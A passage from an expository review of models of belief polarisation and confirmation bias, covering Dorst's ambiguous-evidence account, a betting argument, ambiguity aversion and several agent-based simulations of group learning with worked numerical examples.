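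Kelly thinks people should become less confident once they know that they scrutinise evidence selectively. Dorst thinks they can know this and still polarise rationally, provided that failing to find a flaw leaves them unsure what to think. But the simulations assume that this is true of every search for a flaw, and that the two groups have different skills from the start. Dorst also cites evidence that people stop favouring congenial studies when they are made to scrutinise both sides equally, but not when they are told to be accurate. This fits his account, but it would also fit a less charitable one. He also assumes that people polarise after reading mixed evidence, which the better-controlled experiments have seldom found.

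Dorst explains how the groups come to differ by pointing to the arguments people hear from those around them. He suggests that people recognise good arguments as good more easily than they recognise bad ones as bad. Most people can see that "Whenever Jack has a gun, it's a weekend; it was Monday; so he had no gun" is valid. The fallacy is harder to see if the first part becomes "Every weekend, Jack has a gun". In one of his examples, hearing an argument of unknown quality for a claim raises a listener's credence from 0.50 to 0.53 on average. If listeners always found the flaw in a bad argument, their credence would not shift in a predictable direction. Dorst calls this part of the theory speculative.

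### The full-prior reply and the bet

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of ambiguous evidence. It argues that if Haley can have a credence that there is a word, she can also have one in every combination of whether there is a word and what she might observe. Bayes' rule then determines how she should update on any observation, and she cannot expect her credence to move in a particular direction. If how a string looks matters, her feeling that it looks like a word should be one of the observations.

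Suppose a string feels word-like in two-thirds of the cases where Haley has missed a word and in one-third of the cases where there is none. After a failed search, the feeling doubles her odds that there is a word from 1/2 to 1, which gives a credence of 0.50. Its absence halves them to 1/4, which gives a credence of 0.20. When she takes the look of the string into account in this way, her average credence over all outcomes is again 0.50.

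Dorst anticipates this objection. Standard updating requires Haley to be certain whether she had the feeling, and he thinks there may be no description of her experience, however detailed, that she could always apply with certainty. He says his critics assume that anyone who can distinguish two possibilities at all can do so without doubt. His description of human perception is fair, but it does not establish that the doubts will lean one way. Haley could be unsure whether a string felt word-like and still, on average, give failed searches their due weight.

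The LessWrong post agrees with Dorst that nobody can keep track of credences in so many combinations, and that the resulting approximations may make people polarise predictably, but it counts this as a failure of rationality. In a comment on the same forum, Dorst takes "rational" to mean doing the best one can to get to the truth, so someone with limited resources can be rational while falling short of the ideal. They therefore disagree partly about whether to judge Haley against an ideal reasoner or against what she could have managed in seven seconds.

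A reader's comment beneath the post tries to settle the question with a bet. The reader takes Haley's expected credence in heads after the search to be 0.52. He pays her $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads, then $0.48 for her promise to hand over, after the search, a ticket worth $1 if it landed tails. One ticket must win, so he is certain to receive $1 for the $0.98 he paid.

Haley can refuse the second trade. Before the search her credence in tails is 0.50, so she should want $0.50 for the promise, whatever price she expects to put on the ticket later. In Dorst's model, she holds out for more than she will soon think the ticket is worth because she expects her later credences to be closer to the truth but to lean towards heads. A thermometer can likewise be more reliable than a guess and still tend to read high.

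Dorst proves only that nobody can guarantee a profit from Haley with bets whose terms are fixed in advance. Someone who trades with her after each search, at the price she then thinks fair, can still make money on average. If he buys a tails ticket from her every time, he breaks even when she has found a word, loses $0.33 when she has missed one and gains $0.33 when there is none, which averages to a profit of about eight cents per search. Rabin and Schrag's learner loses money on average in a similar way.

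### People who dislike unknown probabilities

Economists usually use "ambiguous" in a different sense, for questions where people are unsure of the probabilities themselves. Many people dislike this uncertainty and will pay to avoid it. Baliga and colleagues show that such people can polarise even if they agree on what every signal means.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, a person predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question by naming a number between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), and her loss is the squared distance from the truth. Naming 0.5 gives the same loss whatever the answer, so someone who dislikes ambiguity predicts closer to 0.5 than she otherwise would. Before she sees any signal, she plans what to predict after each one. Her beliefs must then change in whatever way keeps her willing to follow the plan.

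Suppose a signal can be high, neutral or low. If the answer is yes, the probabilities of these signals are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. If the answer is no, they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Ann has a credence of 0.80 in yes and a moderate dislike of ambiguity (a coefficient of 1 in their formula). Her best plan is to predict 0.64 after the neutral signal.

When that signal arrives, a Bayesian would not change her credence, because the likelihood ratio is 1. But Ann had been counting on the chance of a low signal to protect her if the answer was no, and that chance is now gone. With a credence of 0.80, she would now prefer to hedge more and predict 0.61. She will want to keep predicting 0.64 only if her credence rises to 0.84. Ben starts at 0.20 and falls to 0.16 by the same reasoning, so the two have polarised after a signal that favoured neither answer.

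Baliga and colleagues prove that this polarisation can happen only after intermediate signals, because the strongest signal in either direction moves everyone's beliefs the same way. Two people who begin with identical beliefs can also polarise if one first sees a high signal and the other a low one, and then both see a neutral one. Baliga and colleagues offer this as an explanation of Darley and Gross's schoolgirl experiment.

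Haley doubts her own reading of the evidence, whereas Ann knows what she has seen and what it means. Ann updates as she does to protect herself against uncertainty, and she departs from Bayes' rule to do it. Baliga and colleagues defend this by arguing that any other way of updating would lead her to abandon a plan she judged best at the outset. Dorst places their model among those in which people should expect their updates to make them less accurate. It is also doubtful whether Ann's 0.84 is a credence in the ordinary sense, because the neutral signal carried no information about the answer and the number rose only to keep her prediction where she had planned it.

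## Groups that share evidence but reject some of it

Haley does her word searches alone, but scientists and most other people also learn from what others have found, and they can choose which findings to believe. In Bowen and colleagues' model, friends filter the news by holding some of it back. In other models, agents share all their evidence, but the recipients reject some of it or disagree about what it shows.

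These models usually count a group as polarised if it fails to reach consensus. Stable polarisation would last for ever, so it is a form of limit disagreement. Transient polarisation ends in agreement, though reaching agreement may take a very long time.

### Agents who doubt surprising results

Gabriel and O'Connor (2024), in *Can confirmation bias improve group learning*, simulate a group that has to find the better of two options, such as two treatments for a disease. Option B succeeds with probability 0.5 and option A with probability 0.5 - ε, where ε is 0.001 in the main results. Each agent keeps a count of successes and failures for each option, starting from random numbers between 0 and 4. Her estimate of an option's success rate is its successes divided by its total. In each round, every agent:

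1. tests the option with the higher estimate 1,000 times;
2. shares the result with the agents she is connected to;
3. adds her own result to her counts;
4. calculates λ for each result she receives, which is the probability her current beliefs gave to exactly that number of successes;
5. accepts the result with probability λ^t and adds it to her counts, or else discards it.

The number t sets the strength of the bias. If t is 0, she accepts everything and is an ordinary Bayesian. The table shows how often she accepts results with three values of λ.

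| t | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.025 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 trials, any exact number of successes is improbable. Someone who is certain that an option succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of 0.025, and someone who considers every success rate equally likely gives every result a probability of about 0.001. These agents therefore reject most of the results they receive, including those that match their expectations perfectly. They reject surprising results even more often. If an agent has seen 5,000 successes in 10,000 trials and t is 0.5, she accepts a result of 500 successes 16% of the time and a result of 450 successes 1.6% of the time.

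Groups of these agents always reach consensus, with everyone testing the same option. While some agents test B and others test A, each camp keeps receiving the other's results and eventually accepts some of them, so a split cannot last. If the group settles on A, it stays wrong because nobody is producing new evidence about B.

Groups with a stronger bias reach the right consensus more often. A group goes wrong when everyone gives up on B too soon after an unlucky run of results. Biased agents who favour B are slower to accept such results, so they keep testing it longer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman had already found a similar benefit in groups whose members have fewer connections to one another.

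The benefit depends on the problem being hard. In 1,000 trials, the two options differ by an average of one success, while the number of successes typically varies by about 16 either way. A larger group makes the problem easier. In random networks with t at 0.25, 76% of groups with 4 agents reached the right consensus, compared with 95% of groups with 9 and nearly 100% of groups with 25. If the options differ more, almost every group gets the right answer with or without the bias.

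It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from confirmation bias and how much from slower learning of any kind. A comparison with agents who reject the same share of results at random would help separate the two. Gabriel and O'Connor report a second version in which acceptance depends on which option a result supports. If an agent thinks A has a 90% chance of doing better than B in a further test, and t is 0.5, she accepts results favouring A about 95% of the time and results favouring B about 32% of the time. In this version too, a stronger bias improves the group's chances.

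The 2026 chapter *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* restates the main finding and shows how much the bias can delay consensus. Unbiased groups all reached consensus within 10,000 rounds. With t at 0.75, up to 5% of groups had still not done so after 30,000 rounds, by which time each agent had run 30 million trials. The chapter also reports that the bias helps less when each test consists of only 10 trials. Any particular result is then more probable, so agents accept more results. The same value of t can therefore represent a strong or a weak bias, depending on the number of trials per test.

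### A cut-off makes disagreement permanent

Gabriel and O'Connor then replace the probability of acceptance with a threshold. An agent discards every result whose λ is below the threshold and accepts the rest. Groups now sometimes split permanently, and this happens more often when the threshold is stricter. On average, fewer agents end up with true beliefs, although a very lenient threshold can slightly increase the number.

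To see why, suppose that Ann's counts for B are one success and three failures, so she expects B to succeed 25% of the time. She tests only A, which succeeds about half the time. A colleague then reports that B succeeded in 500 of 1,000 trials. Under Ann's beliefs, the probability of exactly that result was 0.00075.

Under the first rule, with t at 0.5, she has a 2.7% chance of accepting this report. She will probably accept one like it within a few dozen rounds, and that single report will raise her estimate for B from 0.25 to 0.499. But if she discards every result with a λ below 0.001, she will reject this report and almost every later one, because her counts for B do not change and the next report looks just as improbable to her. She would accept a report of 422 successes or fewer, but B produces one only about once in two million tests, and it would confirm her low opinion of B.

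Ann applies Bayes' rule correctly to the evidence she accepts but, like Rabin and Schrag's learner, mistakenly ignores how she came to have it. Someone who noticed that she had thrown away hundreds of reports, all with about 500 successes, would have good reason to doubt her estimate.

### Distrust of people who disagree

Ann rejects results because of their content, whereas agents in an earlier model, from *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017), distrust results because of who reports them. The paper's motivating case is a dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each considers the other's research unreliable.

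Everyone in this model knows that A succeeds half the time. B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and in fact it is better. Agents whose credence that B is better exceeds 0.5 test B, and the others use A, which teaches them nothing new. Everyone sees everyone else's results, but trusts a result less the further its author's credence is from her own. O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. With their main formula for trust, the rule simplifies to:

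new credence = old credence + (1 - m × d) × (the change if she fully trusted the result)

The distance between the two agents' credences is d, and m sets how quickly trust falls as d grows. Once m × d reaches 1, an agent ignores the other's result.

For example, suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, and the alternative hypothesis is that it succeeds 40%. Ann's credence that B is better is 0.60, and Ben's is 0.20. Ann tests B ten times and gets seven successes, which raises her credence to 0.88. She runs another ten tests with the same result, and her credence rises to 0.97.

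| Ben's credence that B is better | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Ann's tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After her first test | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| After her second test | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

When m is 2, the first test raises Ben's credence in B a little and Ann's much more. Although the test is good evidence, it leaves them more than 0.5 apart, so Ben ignores Ann's second test and will ignore all her later ones as long as her credence stays above 0.77.

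Across all the values that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 50% of simulated groups polarised, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the falsehood. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on the values chosen. The more robust finding is that stable polarisation requires some distance between credences at which one agent stops influencing another. If m is 1, only agents with credences of exactly 0 and 1 would ignore each other, and every group eventually agrees, though this takes two or three times as long as with no distrust. If m is 1.1, someone with a credence of 0.04 ignores someone with a credence of 0.99, and groups can stay split.

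In another version, agents treat results from colleagues whose beliefs are very distant from their own as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Ann's second test would then lower Ben's credence from 0.27 to 0.23 while raising hers. This is polarisation in the strict sense, whereas in the main version Ben's credence stops changing.

O'Connor and Weatherall consider this distrust a reasonable shortcut, though they do not claim it is fully rational. Someone who believes many false things is probably a worse source than someone who doesn't. They also point out that one can always describe their agents as following Bayes' rule exactly, given suitable beliefs about how likely a colleague is to report a result that did not occur. Those beliefs are hard to justify, since everyone in the model reports honestly and Ben distrusts Ann only because they disagree about B. A follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic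 Factionalization* (2018), gives agents several beliefs and lets their trust depend on all of them.

When B is much better than A, the evidence is stronger and groups polarise less often, because the results move sceptics further before beliefs diverge. With enough distrust, nearly all groups still polarise. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking researchers with intermediate views to review the evidence, since both sides might still listen to them.

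### Groups with no outside evidence

*A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias* (Nishi and Masuda, 2013) extends Rabin and Schrag's model of a learner who misreads evidence to a group whose members get signals only from each other. Everyone starts undecided between two opinions, A and B, neither of which is correct. At each step, one agent listens to another, who gives a signal for A or B that reflects her own credence with reliability θ. As in Rabin and Schrag's model, if the signal contradicts the opinion the listener currently favours, the listener misreads it with probability q.

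Without misreading, all 1,000 simulated groups of 100 agents reached agreement, with about half of the groups settling on each opinion. With misreading, two agents can end up disagreeing only if q is above 1 - 1/(2θ), the same threshold that Rabin and Schrag found for a single learner. In groups of 100, a small amount of misreading is enough for agents to end up disagreeing.

Larger groups are more vulnerable because a dissenter in a large group may have allies. Suppose everyone is already confident, and a proportion s of the signals an agent hears support her side. She perceives support with probability s + q(1 - s), and her opinion tends to strengthen if this is above one half. When θ is 0.99, this requires the following amounts of misreading:

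| Starting point | Misreading needed to sustain the split |
|---|---|
| Two agents who disagree | 49% |
| Ten agents, divided equally | 10% |
| 100 agents, divided equally | 1% |
| 100 agents, one of whom disagrees with the rest | 49% |

In an evenly divided group, an agent hears almost as many welcome signals as unwelcome ones, so it only has to misread a few unwelcome signals for the welcome ones to outnumber them. A lone dissenter hears almost only unwelcome signals, so it has to misread many more. In Nishi and Masuda's simulations, the rate of misreading needed for lasting disagreement fell quickly as the group grew if it started as two equal camps, but stayed near 50% for every group size if it started with a single dissenter.

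Further discussion does not help these agents, because they can learn only each other's opinions. *When facts fail* (2018) describes a network in which biased agents replace some unwelcome signals with welcome ones and pass the replacements on. This can spread errors to agents who would not have made them themselves.

### Filtering the truth through one's own opinion

The agents of Sobkowicz (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics Model Based on Cognitive Biases of Complex Agents*, never meet. They all hear repeatedly from one accurate source about a quantity on a scale from -1 to 1, whose true value is 0.6. Each agent's belief is a distribution over the scale. Before updating on what the source says, she filters it through her current belief:

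new belief ∝ old belief × source × [f × old belief + (1 - f)]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and f is the strength of the filter. The last term stands for a flat distribution, which does not affect the update. If f is 0, the formula is Bayes' rule, and if f is 1, the agent counts her old belief twice at every step.

The full filter sharply limits how far repeated messages can move a belief. Suppose Carla's belief is a normal curve centred on -0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the source's message is a normal curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4, as in the simulations. Ignoring the ends of the scale, one unfiltered message would move her average to -0.67, and 100 would move it to 0.41. With the full filter, her average also approaches -0.67 but never passes it, however many messages she receives, because each time she hears from the source she doubles the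 weight of everything she already believes.

In the simulations, agents with the full filter settled on fixed opinions in fewer than ten steps. Opinions came close to consensus only when f was about 0.02 or less. Sobkowicz also simulated imperfect memory by letting agents who ignored a message become less certain again, with their belief spreading back towards its original width. If enough of their certainty faded, all the agents learned the truth within a few hundred steps, even with the full filter.

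Sobkowicz also tried a filter based on the average belief of an agent's political group. With this filter, small changes to f could have large effects. The group that started furthest from the truth kept its original opinion when f was 0.43, but moved to the centre of the scale when f was 0.42. At 0.42, enough members changed their minds early on to shift the group's average, and this shift then led the other members to change their minds too.

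### Accepting everything and still splitting

*Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* (Michelini, Osorio and colleagues, 2023) shows that a group can split even if nobody rejects any evidence. The agents all see the same experiments, believe all the data and start with a credence of 0.5 in a true hypothesis H. But they disagree about what H predicts, so they assign different likelihood ratios to the results.

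Each trial in an experiment gives a 1 or a 0. In the main results, H is true and 1s appear 50% of the time. If H were false, they would appear 60% of the time. Everyone knows the 60% figure, but each agent has her own view of the 50% figure. After each experiment, agents update by Bayes' rule and then discuss what H predicts. Each adopts the average view of those whose opinions about both this prediction and H itself are close enough to her own. She then reassesses all the past data.

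As data accumulate, an agent whose view of the prediction is between 40% and 60% will tend to move towards H, and an agent outside that range will tend to move away from it. Michelini and colleagues illustrate this with three scientists, Luke, Wilma and Heidi. Suppose their views are 30%, 50% and 70%, and exactly half the trials give a 1.

| | Luke | Wilma | Heidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of 1s if H is true | 30% | 50% | 70% |
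| Credence in H after 10 trials | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Credence in H after 100 trials | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Luke rejects H because he expected fewer 1s, and Heidi rejects it because she expected more. Suppose people discuss the prediction only if their credences in H are within 0.3 of each other and their predictions are within 30 percentage points. If the first experiment has 10 trials, Wilma can talk to both of the others. Luke's prediction rises to 40% and Heidi's falls to 60%, which brings them close enough to talk to each other. After another 10 trials and a second discussion, all three predict 50%, and they go on to learn that H is true. If the first experiment has 100 trials, Wilma's credence is already too far from the others' for any discussion. All three keep their original predictions, so Wilma becomes certain of H, and Luke and Heidi become certain that it is false.

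More data per experiment therefore made the right consensus less likely in the simulations, mainly when agents refused to discuss predictions that differed from their own by more than a limit set between 20 and 40 percentage points. Most of the decline came from increasing the number of trials per experiment from 5 to 25. If agents were much more or much less willing to talk, the size of the experiments made little difference. With smaller experiments, however, consensus took longer and was occasionally wrong.

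The harm comes from collecting a lot of data before discussing what it means. Agents who run small experiments eventually see just as much data, but they have more chances to settle their differences. This supports Benoît and Dubra's advice to seek agreement on the second question before gathering more evidence on the first.

However, discussion looks especially useful in this model because the agents' initial predictions are spread evenly around the correct one, so averaging them tends to produce the right answer. If most scientists shared a mistaken assumption, discussion could pass it to the rest.

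### When the simulation stops

The effect of further evidence varies between these models, and so does the point at which the researchers stop and record the outcome.

| Model | When a run ends | Does more evidence help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and O'Connor, some chance of acceptance | When the group reaches consensus | Yes, though slowly |
| Gabriel and O'Connor, cut-off | When opinions are stable | Not for agents who discard it |
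| O'Connor and Weatherall | At consensus, or when every remaining sceptic ignores the believers | Only while credences are close enough |
| Nishi and Masuda | When everyone has perceived at least 500 more signals for one side than the other | There is no outside evidence, and more signals can entrench a split |
| Sobkowicz | After a set time, up to 50,000 steps in some comparisons | Only with a very weak filter or imperfect memory |
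| Michelini and colleagues | When everyone is at least 99% sure either way, or after 5,000 steps | Not always, if much of it arrives between discussions |

The time limit hardly matters in Michelini and colleagues' model, since only about six runs in a thousand reached it. It matters more in Sobkowicz's model, where the boundary between groups that learned the truth and groups that stayed divided became sharper with time when he compared results after 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps. Some agents who seem stuck after 1,000 steps are therefore still changing their beliefs, but slowly.

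In models without evidence, where agents average one another's opinions, confirmation bias similarly delays agreement in some cases and permanently prevents it in others. *A Formal Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2021) proves that opinions in a connected network converge despite confirmation bias, unless agents begin so far apart that only those who already agree can influence each other. In *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020), consensus fails once the bias is strong enough to cut some agents off from the rest of the network.

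The boundary is mathematically sharp but may be impossible to observe. If Gabriel and O'Connor had stopped their simulations early, many groups that were going to agree would have looked polarised, much like those with a cut-off. O'Connor and Weatherall tried a version in which distant colleagues always keep a little influence. Consensus was then certain in theory, but took so long that they call the polarisation "effectively stable". Real researchers may have only a few dozen studies to learn from, in which case the guarantee of eventual agreement is little help in predicting whether they will agree in their lifetimes.
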